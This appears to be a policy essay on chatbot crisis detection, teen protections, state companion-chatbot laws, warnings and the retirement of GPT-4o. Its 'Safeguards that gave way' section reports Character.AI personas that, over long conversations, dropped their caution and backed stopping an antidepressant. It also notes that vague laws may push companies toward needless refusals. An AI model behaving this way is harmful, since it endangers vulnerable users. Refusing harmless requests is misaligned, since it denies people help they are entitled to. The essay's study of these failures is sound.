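| What a user at risk sees | Local helplines and encouragement to contact professionals or loved ones | A banner with helplines and a safety-plan tool | One-touch access to a crisis hotline |
| Human review of flagged conversations | Yes, before an alert goes to anyone | None described for self-harm | None described |
| Alerts to family or friends | A contact the adult has chosen, or a teenager's linked parent | None described | None described |
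| Calls to the police | For imminent and credible danger to others | None described | None described |
| Under-18s | Allowed, with extra protections | Not allowed | Allowed, with extra protections |

In September 2025, OpenAI also began routing some conversations with signs of acute distress to slower reasoning models, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). The company said these models apply safety rules more consistently.

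Trusted Contact, which OpenAI introduced in May 2026, lets an adult nominate another adult as a contact. If the automated system detects a serious concern about self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person and suggests ways to start the conversation. A small team of trained reviewers then looks at the case, aiming to do so within an hour. If they agree that the concern is serious, the contact gets a short message that gives the general reason and suggests checking in, but includes no transcript. OpenAI acknowledges that some messages will be mistaken.

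The feature helps only people who have set it up, and NPR found it hard to discover. A new user who tried ChatGPT at NPR's request was not told about it, and when she asked about it in voice mode, the assistant at first suggested that she was thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that adoption was good but gave no numbers. Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention clinic, pointed out that people who are seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden and may not want to nominate anyone. Another psychologist, Ursula Whiteside, said that people in her peer support groups had asked for an option like this that they could set up while they were thinking clearly.

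Claude's banner comes from a detection system separate from the model that writes the replies. According to Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, users can dismiss the banner, it has no consequences for their account, and the company sends nothing about the conversation to the helpline. Anthropic has an internal procedure for concerns that reach it in other ways, such as a report from a worried relative, but it doesn't say what its staff may then do. According to its transparency pages, Anthropic also processes emergency police requests for data.

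Google updated Gemini in April 2026 so that the hotline option, once it appears, stays visible for the rest of the conversation. Users no longer have to choose between the referral and the chat.

OpenAI's policy on contacting the police treats danger to others differently from danger to oneself. In 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it "may be reasonable" to notify the authorities about a suicidal minor whose parents the company could not reach, according to ConsumerAffairs' *ChatGPT may alert authorities when it detects suicidal thoughts in minors*. The policy OpenAI set out in April 2026 did not include this step. The company made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no baseline for comparison, as Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. It plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027, according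 to Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*.

### Estimating a user's age

Protections for teenagers depend on knowing which users are teenagers, and users can lie about their age. OpenAI tries to predict which users are under 18. In October 2026, it said it was working to give those users stricter limits on information that could be misused for violence, even if their chats show no violent intent (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits*, 2026).

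Anthropic requires users to be 18 and to confirm it when they sign up. If someone mentions being younger, a classifier flags the conversation for review, and the company closes the account once it has confirmed the user's age. In December 2025 it was also developing a classifier for subtler signs that a user is under 18. This keeps children away from a product that nobody has tested on them. But a 16-year-old who confides in Claude and mentions school may lose the account during a bad week, and others will learn to hide signs of their age.

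Even when a developer knows that a user is a teenager, its other safeguards can fail. Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute sent more than 4,000 prompts to ChatGPT before and after OpenAI launched its version for teenagers. Testers wrote explicitly about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to parent accounts, and no parent received an alert. OpenAI replied that the testing did not reflect how its safeguards work, according to Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026). A real teenager's account would have a longer history, which might make detection easier. Still, OpenAI advertises the alerts to parents, who would reasonably expect an explicit statement to trigger one.

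### A hypothetical detector

Rare dangers are difficult to detect even with a good classifier. Suppose that 1,500 of an assistant's 1,000,000 users are at risk, a rate of 0.15% taken from OpenAI's estimate. A classifier with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity would flag 90% of the people at risk and wrongly flag 1% of everyone else. That amounts to 1,350 people who are at risk and 9,985 who are not.

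| | At risk | Not at risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,350 | 9,985 | 11,335 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 988,515 | 988,665 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

Only 1,350 of the 11,335 flags, or about 12%, are correct. The detector rarely flags someone who is fine, but so many people are fine that the false flags outnumber the correct ones. OpenAI makes the same point in a footnote to its October 2025 figures, comparing its task to testing for a rare disease.

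Catching everyone at risk would barely raise the share of correct flags, to 13%. Raising the specificity to 99.9% instead would bring it to 57%, because the detector would wrongly flag only about 1,000 people.

Human reviewers could remove many of the false alarms, but this detector would flag about 10 million people a week if it were applied to 900 million weekly users. At five minutes each, checking them would take more than 21,000 full-time reviewers. OpenAI's small team can handle the work partly because Trusted Contact covers only people who signed up for it. OpenAI may also send reviewers only the clearest cases, which would mean missing more of the others.

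The same arithmetic explains why OpenAI was cautious about its estimates. A developer that knows its detector's error rates can correct for them and work out how many users are at risk without knowing which ones. But if it believed the specificity was 99% when it was really 98.9%, it would estimate that 0.26% of users were at risk when the true share was 0.15%, an error of more than 1,000 people in every million.

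Age is easier to estimate because minors are not rare. If 10% of users were under 18, a detector with the same accuracy would be right about 91% of the users it flagged.

### Why a banner is easier to justify than a call to the police

In the example, the detector wrongly flags between seven and eight people for each person it rightly flags. A response is worth making if the good it does for that one person outweighs the harm it does to the others. A helpline banner irritates the others only for a moment, so it is worth showing even if it seldom helps. Anthropic reasons this way when it writes that it would rather offer support that someone doesn't need than miss someone who does.

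Sending the police fails the same test. Officers would visit seven or eight people who were writing a novel, grieving or exaggerating, and some of them might be hospitalized against their will. The visit could also harm the person who really was at risk, and deter others from confiding.

Doctors reduce false alarms by following a positive screening test with a more accurate one. The easiest second test for an assistant is to ask the user directly about suicidal thoughts, and Anthropic's longer evaluations check whether Claude asks clarifying questions. Human review could come next, then a message to someone the user had chosen, and a call to emergency services only if the danger was clear and immediate. Most false alarms should have been ruled out by that stage.

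Even mild responses become a problem if they come too often. If the detector wrongly flagged a random 1% of users each week, it would flag about 41% of them at least once in a year. In practice it probably flags the same people repeatedly, such as crime writers, nurses and the recently bereaved, who would learn to ignore the banner. Anthropic limits the repetition by waiting about two hours before showing the banner again.

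### Does the power to detect create a duty to act?

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old health policy analyst, had a therapist, close parents and a best friend. According to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), she told none of them about her suicidal thoughts before she died by suicide. That left only OpenAI to respond to what she had written to ChatGPT.

Being able to help does not usually create a legal duty to do so. In most US states, a strong swimmer may legally walk past a drowning stranger. But the law makes exceptions for people who helped cause the danger and for those who begin a rescue but carry it out carelessly. The families suing OpenAI argue that its product contributed to the danger. The exception for careless rescuers could discourage companies from offering help, because a company that offers to alert a relative takes on a legal risk that a company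 offering nothing avoids.

The moral case for a duty to act is strongest where acting takes little effort. The developer has already processed the message and has to write a reply anyway, so it can easily include a helpline number. It should do at least that whenever its system detects danger, whatever its advertising promised. Its duty to do more should grow with its confidence that the danger is real. A developer that does nothing after hundreds of flags on one account, as the Raines allege, is hard to defend, because hundreds of flags are much less likely to be a false alarm than a single flag is.

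A father who is suing Google over his son's death wants a court to impose some of these duties. He asks that Gemini be required to refer users to crisis services when they express suicidal thoughts and to end conversations that involve self-harm, according to CTV News' *Google adds Gemini crisis features amid lawsuit over user's suicide*. With the error rates in the example, mandatory referral would be easy to accept, but ending conversations would cut off several people who were in no danger for each person who was.

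### Could a developer avoid the duty by not looking?

If a flag creates a duty to act, a developer might decide it is safer not to have a detector. Critics cite OpenAI's estimates as evidence against it, but they would have no such figures to quote from a company that measured nothing.

Negligence law gives such a company little protection, because courts judge it by what a careful company would have known. Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, courts also treat people as knowing a fact if they believed it was probably true and deliberately avoided confirming it. The US Supreme Court applied the doctrine to a company in a 2011 patent case, *Global-Tech v. SEB*. A developer without a detector would not know that a particular user was in danger. But after OpenAI published its estimates and the press reported them worldwide, the developer could hardly deny knowing that some of its users were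 in danger.

Choosing not to monitor conversations can also be reasonable. A developer might encrypt them so that its own staff can't read them, or release a model for people to run on their own computers. Both choices protect users' privacy but make central monitoring difficult or impossible. What else a developer does with conversations can help show whether it is protecting privacy or avoiding responsibility. If it analyses them to choose advertisements or block copyrighted song lyrics, it can't plausibly cite privacy as its reason for not looking for signs that a user may be suicidal.

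Legislatures can remove much of the advantage of ignorance by requiring detection. California already requires companion chatbots to have a crisis protocol, and a bill that the state's Board of Behavioral Sciences reviewed in April 2026 would require their operators to have policies for detecting credible expressions of crisis. But a company could comply with such a rule with a poor detector. A better rule would require developers to test their detectors on conversations that clinicians had already assessed, and to publish how many people in danger the detectors missed and how many others they wrongly flagged, neither of which OpenAI has published.

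## Do notices and restrictions protect users?

A developer that can't tell which users are in danger can still show everyone a notice or limit what people do with its assistant. US states increasingly require both, and eleven had chatbot laws by June 2026 (Eichen and Leong, *Chatbot laws*, 2026). Little evidence shows that these measures protect users, and some of the most useful evidence is about drugs.

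### What California and New York require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since January 2026, applies to AI systems that give "adaptive, human-like responses" and can meet a user's social needs. The operator must publish a crisis protocol that refers users who express suicidal thoughts to a helpline or similar service. It must disclose that the chatbot is not human only if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was. At least every three hours, it must also remind users it knows to be minors that the chatbot is artificial and that they should take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

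From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they issued. These counts will be hard to interpret because a rise could mean that more users were in danger, that the detector had improved or that it was raising more false alarms. The law also doesn't require operators to report what happened to users after a referral.

New York's law took effect in November 2025 and requires reminders for adults too. The New York State Senate's *§ 1702. Notifications* (2025) requires operators to tell users that they are not communicating with a human at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours after that. The New York State Senate's *§ 1701. Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) adds a crisis protocol much like California's. Users can't sue under this law. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day,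 which go to a suicide prevention fund, according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*.

Both states passed stricter rules for children in 2026. California's law is known as Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, whose parents are suing OpenAI. The company supported the law, according to Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026). From July 2027, children's use will be limited by default to one hour per session and two hours per day, under the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). Push notifications must be off, and so must memory of earlier conversations, with some exceptions from age 16. Only a parent can change these settings. Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from flattering children excessively, claiming to have emotions or encouraging them to rely on it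 for emotional support.

Under the measure, when a threat of self-harm is credible and imminent, an operator may connect the child directly to a crisis line instead of alerting a parent. The operator must try to tell a parent if it knows that the conversations have led to serious self-harm. This is less strict than the rule Lecher describes, in which operators will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

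The law also repeals the three-hour reminder for known minors, apparently from January 2027, six months before most of the replacement rules apply.

New York's newer law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and bans a dozen "unsafe" features for users under 18, as Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. The features listed in the bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), include flattery, suggestions that the chatbot has human emotions, and unprompted questions about the user's feelings. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation.

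Banning one of these features could make children less safe. The New York bill would bar a chatbot from using information about a child's health or personal life from an earlier session, or from more than 12 hours before. OpenAI's safety summaries do this by carrying notes about a worrying conversation into a later one. If a 16-year-old mentioned suicidal thoughts on Monday, the assistant might have to ignore that on Wednesday. California's law makes an exception for information needed to keep the child safe, but the New York bill does not.

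### Does a general assistant count as a companion?

These laws differ most in what they count as a companion chatbot.

| Law | What brings a product within it | Does it cover a general assistant? |
|---|---|---|
| California, both laws | The capacity to meet social needs and sustain a relationship | Probably |
| New York, 2025 | A design that simulates a relationship in three listed ways | Doubtful |
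| New York, 2026 | Ongoing, adaptive conversation with generative AI | Yes, for minors |

California's definition depends on what a system can do, so a developer can't avoid it by saying companionship was never the purpose. In *Adam's Law*, Eichen and Leong (2026) expect it to cover some general-purpose chatbots. The definition exempts bots used "only" for customer service, productivity and similar purposes, but people plainly use ChatGPT for more than that. In *The Rest of the West*, the Future of Privacy Forum reads the definition the same way and thinks it could even include tutoring and coaching tools.

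New York's definition is narrower. The New York State Senate's *§ 1700. Definitions* (2025) covers only systems designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship by doing all three of these things: remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. ChatGPT can do the first and third, but when someone has just described a divorce, asking how she is coping is arguably not unprompted. The law also exempts systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance. A developer could stay outside the law partly by advertising its assistant as a work tool, however people use it.

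The 2026 law largely removes that option for minors, because it exempts a productivity tool only if the tool can't respond on other topics, and a general assistant responds on nearly any topic.

Even where the laws apply, they would change little for Ruth, the bookkeeper who talks to her assistant about her divorce for an hour or so each night. In California she would probably see no disclosure, since she knows she is talking to software. In New York she would usually see at most one short notice a night, because she would stop before the three-hour reminder.

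### Reminders that a chatbot is not human

Supporters of reminders accept that users already know a chatbot is not human. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, argued that people start to treat it as human anyway, and that a reminder interrupts the process of becoming attached (Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*).

A randomised trial offers limited support for part of this theory. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people either to chat with Replika or to play word games. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that, after 21 days, the chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships among the 183 participants. But people who wanted social connection saw the chatbot as more human-like, and those who saw it that way reported larger effects on their dealings with other people. Reminders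 that made a chatbot seem less human might therefore reduce its influence. The trial didn't test reminders, though, and it didn't randomise how human the chatbot seemed, so some other trait could explain the link.

Disclosing that a message came from AI can reduce the comfort it gives. In *AI Can Help People Feel Heard, but an AI Label Diminishes This Impact* (2024), Yin, Jia and Wakslak found that AI-written messages made people feel more heard than human-written ones, but that people felt less heard once they learned a message came from AI. This is a good reason to require disclosure, because comfort that depends on a false belief is a kind of deception. The finding applies less to Ruth, who has known from the start that she is talking to an AI.

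Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study health and media, argue that reminding users they are talking to a chatbot could harm some of them. In an opinion paper described in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, they doubt that mandatory reminders would do much for people who knowingly seek out a chatbot. Someone who turned to it out of loneliness might feel worse when reminded that it isn't a person. The risk probably depends on the subject of the conversation, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say*, so the same reminder might be harmless in a less emotional exchange. Campos-Castillo also suggests that a reminder could make a distressed person want to join the chatbot in its reality, and cites the final message of a young person who died by suicide.

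One message can't show that reminders are dangerous, and the paper presents an argument rather than an experiment. It calls for research into how reminders affect emotional dependence and which wording works best, as Michigan State University (2026) reports. Legislators have had to write rules without that evidence. According to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026), some states require a reminder every three hours for everyone, others require one only for minors, and Connecticut and Washington require one every hour for minors.

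A reminder is most likely to help when it corrects a user's mistaken belief. People who talked to "Emilie", the Character.AI psychiatrist with an invalid licence number, might have believed that a doctor was involved. A person who has confided in ChatGPT for months is more likely to be wrong about other things, such as whether the conversations are legally confidential or whether the assistant's agreement means she is right. None of the required reminders covers these misunderstandings.

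### Safeguards that gave way

A notice shown at the start of a conversation may also no longer be accurate by the end. Hengesbach and Winters (2026), of the consumer groups U.S. PIRG Education Fund and the Consumer Federation of America, tested four "therapist" characters and one "psychiatrist" on Character.AI for *No license required*. A single researcher played an adult with anxiety and depression who was unhappy with an antidepressant, and had one conversation of roughly 100 to 200 messages with each character.

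The characters at first discouraged the user from stopping the medication without a doctor, but two of them later supported the idea and provided a plan. One therapist character urged caution when the user first raised the subject, at the 48th message, but praised the user's bravery soon after the 60th. At around the 115th, when the user mentioned that a psychiatrist considered the drug helpful, it replied, "Forget the professional advice for a moment." The psychiatrist character opposed the idea until about the 150th message.

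This was a small test of companion personas, so it doesn't show how often ChatGPT or Claude would fail in the same way. The researcher also chose each message based on the last reply and ran each conversation only once, which makes it hard to separate the effects of length and persistence. But a patient who dislikes a drug may well persist, and OpenAI and Anthropic have reported similar weaknesses in long conversations with their own models.

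At two messages a minute, the 115th message would come just before the end of the first hour. A three-hour reminder would be far too late, and even California's one-hour limit for children would not have ended the session. A statement that the chatbot isn't human also would not have corrected all five characters' claims that the conversations were confidential. Character.AI's policies allow it to share user data with third parties.

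Adam's Law deals with weakening safeguards in one situation. To give 16- and 17-year-olds a chatbot with memory by default, an operator must have controls that stop its safety measures from degrading, a protection adults don't have. One option mentioned in the law is to limit long exchanges.

### How doctors respond to disclosures

Drug regulators have more experience with what makes a notice effective. For *Influence of data disclosures on physician decisions about off-label uses*, Chansky, Price and colleagues (2022) interviewed 35 oncologists and 35 primary care doctors in the United States. About two-thirds of those who prescribed off-label had never seen unfavourable data about an off-label use.

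Each doctor read a short report that favoured using a skin cream for an early form of melanoma, together with three different disclosures. The most detailed one reported that in another study the cancer had returned in 9.6% of patients within three years, and 10% had withdrawn because of adverse reactions. The next cited the study and said only that it did not support the report's conclusion. The vaguest said that other results "may not support" the conclusion.

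Doctors preferred the detailed version, and most said it made them unlikely, or less likely, to prescribe the cream for that purpose. Many found the vague version confusing. The size of the effect is uncertain because the doctors were volunteers who saw all three versions and reported their intentions rather than actual prescriptions. Their preference for specific information is still relevant to assistants, whose usual notice is that they can make mistakes. A more useful notice would state how often the model endorses false beliefs in long conversations, which few developers could do today without first measuring it.

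Doctors are trained to read notices that include percentages, but someone in distress at one in the morning may not take them in. Vecchione and colleagues found that many people who relied on assistants for emotional support already understood the risks and carried on because they had few alternatives.

### The antidepressant warnings

A warning can also change behaviour in unintended ways. In 2004 the FDA pooled 24 trials of antidepressants in children and adolescents. About 4% of those on the drugs had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2% on placebo, and nobody in the trials died by suicide. The agency required its most prominent type of warning and in 2007 extended it to young adults. It wanted doctors to watch young patients more closely, not to stop treating them.

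In *Changes in Antidepressant Use by Young People and Suicidal Behavior after FDA Warnings and Media Coverage* (2014), Lu and colleagues analysed records from 11 US health plans. By the second year after the FDA warnings, antidepressant use among adolescents was 31% below what the earlier trend predicted. An indirect measure of suicide attempts, taken from hospital and clinic records, was 22% above its trend. They detected no change in deaths by suicide.

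Researchers still disagree about whether the warnings caused deaths. Critics of the 2014 study replied that its measure was a poor proxy for suicide attempts and that other data showed no such rise. Gibbons and colleagues (2007) had linked falling prescriptions to a 14% rise in the US youth suicide rate between 2003 and 2004, but most of the fall in US prescriptions came later. In a 2024 systematic review, Soumerai and colleagues, who include some of the 2014 researchers, concluded that the warnings had reduced care and that more young people had died by suicide afterwards. Such studies compare periods before and after a warning, so anything else that changed in those years could have contributed.

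The fall in antidepressant prescribing is much better established than its effect on suicide. An alarming notice on an assistant could similarly drive away people who were getting some benefit from it. They would probably lose less than people who went without antidepressants, because at least one antidepressant had been shown to help depressed adolescents and nobody has shown the same for ChatGPT. But the people who left would not necessarily be those at greatest risk. A cautious person with mild sadness might stop using the assistant, while someone strongly attached to it ignored the notice.

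### Refusals, time limits and age limits

Unlike a notice, a restriction doesn't depend on the user's judgement. Its main weakness is that it also affects people the assistant was helping.

Legislators have used broad terms for the conduct they want chatbots to avoid, which may lead companies to refuse more than they need to. Washington's law, for example, requires a protocol for eating disorders. This addresses a danger that many developers have neglected, but the Future of Privacy Forum warns that companies may respond by restricting harmless questions about nutrition. Terms such as "excessive praise" are also open to interpretation. A company that fears lawsuits may decide it is safest to give an unhappy teenager only a helpline number.

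California's time limits are easier to apply, and if OpenAI is right that teenage ChatGPT users average under 15 minutes a day, most teenagers would never notice them. The limits would affect the heavy users whom researchers worry about most. But time spent on homework also counts toward the limits, so a girl who had revised for an exam for two hours could be locked out at ten that night, when she was upset. A developer should at least keep its crisis referrals available after the time runs out. The daily limit also covers only one company's chatbots, so a teenager could switch from ChatGPT to Gemini and start again.

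There is little direct evidence on limits like these. China restricted minors' online gaming in 2019, and Zendle and colleagues (2023) found no credible evidence that heavy play fell afterwards across a large set of games. Their data did not identify players' ages, so they could have missed an effect on children alone. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that legal time limits reduce use.

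Age limits may become more common because excluding minors costs less than complying with the rules for serving them. As Eichen and Leong explain, a California operator that identifies and excludes minors only has to meet the age-check rules and publish how it does so. An operator that admits them also needs risk assessments, parental controls and, eventually, independent audits. The state's proposed rules reject self-declaration, so operators couldn't check ages by asking users to tick a box. A company with few teenage customers therefore has a financial reason to turn them all away, including those who use its assistant safely.

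### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

A developer can also replace the model, which is the most complete restriction short of closing the service. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, the model at the centre of several of the lawsuits, with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Many users protested, some because the change disrupted their work and others because they felt they had lost a companion. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, and Sam Altman acknowledged that withdrawing it so suddenly had been a mistake.

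In September OpenAI introduced a narrower restriction, switching sensitive conversations to more cautious models even for users who had chosen GPT-4o. Some subscribers complained that the company was overriding their choice without telling them. The restriction applied only to conversations that seemed to need it, but it relied on a classifier that could be wrong, and it changed the tone just when the user was most vulnerable. A visible notice would have addressed the complaint about secrecy, but the model would still have changed.

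OpenAI finally retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after two weeks' notice. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That is probably several hundred thousand people, and the share must have been higher among subscribers, who were the only users able to choose GPT-4o.

The safety case for replacing GPT-4o was fairly strong. In an evaluation OpenAI published in October 2025, clinicians compared GPT-4o with an updated GPT-5 on difficult conversations. The newer model gave 52% fewer undesirable replies about suicide and self-harm and 42% fewer about emotional reliance. OpenAI ran these tests itself, and they assessed only the models' replies, so they don't show that fewer users came to harm.

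The evidence on users' reactions comes mostly from people who posted about them. Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 social media posts from the "#Keep4o" protest and found that people were invested in the model mainly because they had built it into their work or formed a bond with it. Being denied a choice helped turn individual complaints into a collective protest. Character.AI users have reacted similarly. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026) found signs of emotional attachment in 4,432 posts, about a fifth of those collected, and some users described intense grief when a character was deleted or became inaccessible.

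These studies show that withdrawing a model can cause distress. They can't show how common grief was, because people who were relieved or indifferent had less reason to post. They also can't show whether the grief lasted or whether anyone became less dependent once the model was gone. That distress is a weak reason to keep an unsafe model indefinitely, since users would only grow more attached.

### Where restricted users go

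A restriction protects people only if what they do instead is safer. They might talk to a friend or a professional, move to another product, or go without support.

Some users clearly move to another service when they lose a companion. When the companion app Soulmate closed in September 2023, Banks surveyed 58 of its users for *Deletion, Departure, Death* (2024). Their reactions ranged from indifference to mourning, and some recreated their companion on another platform. After GPT-4o's removal, some users also tried to reproduce its personality on other models.

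Age checks for pornography in US states suggest that restrictions can send many people to less careful companies. Lang and colleagues (2025) found that after states introduced the checks, searches for the largest site that complied fell by 51%, while searches for the largest site that did not comply rose by 48%. Searches measure interest rather than visits, and people may be choosier about emotional support than about pornography. But a teenager excluded from ChatGPT could find a companion app with weaker safeguards just as quickly. Rules that cover every product, as New York's 2026 law nearly does for minors, reduce this problem but can't reach models that people run on their own computers.

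Evidence that restricted users turn to other people is harder to find. The nearest comparison is the antidepressant warnings, and it is discouraging. Libby and colleagues (2007) found that after the FDA's advice, prescriptions of the most common type of antidepressant for young Americans with depression fell to less than half of the predicted level, with no significant increase in psychotherapy or in the other drugs that might have replaced them. Many of these patients apparently went without treatment. They had already seen a doctor, so they were better placed to find an alternative than most people who confide in an assistant.

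OpenAI could have learned a good deal about this from retiring GPT-4o. Since all users were going to lose the model anyway, the company could have withdrawn it from randomly chosen groups a month or two apart and asked volunteers in each group how they were, whom they were talking to and what else they had started using.
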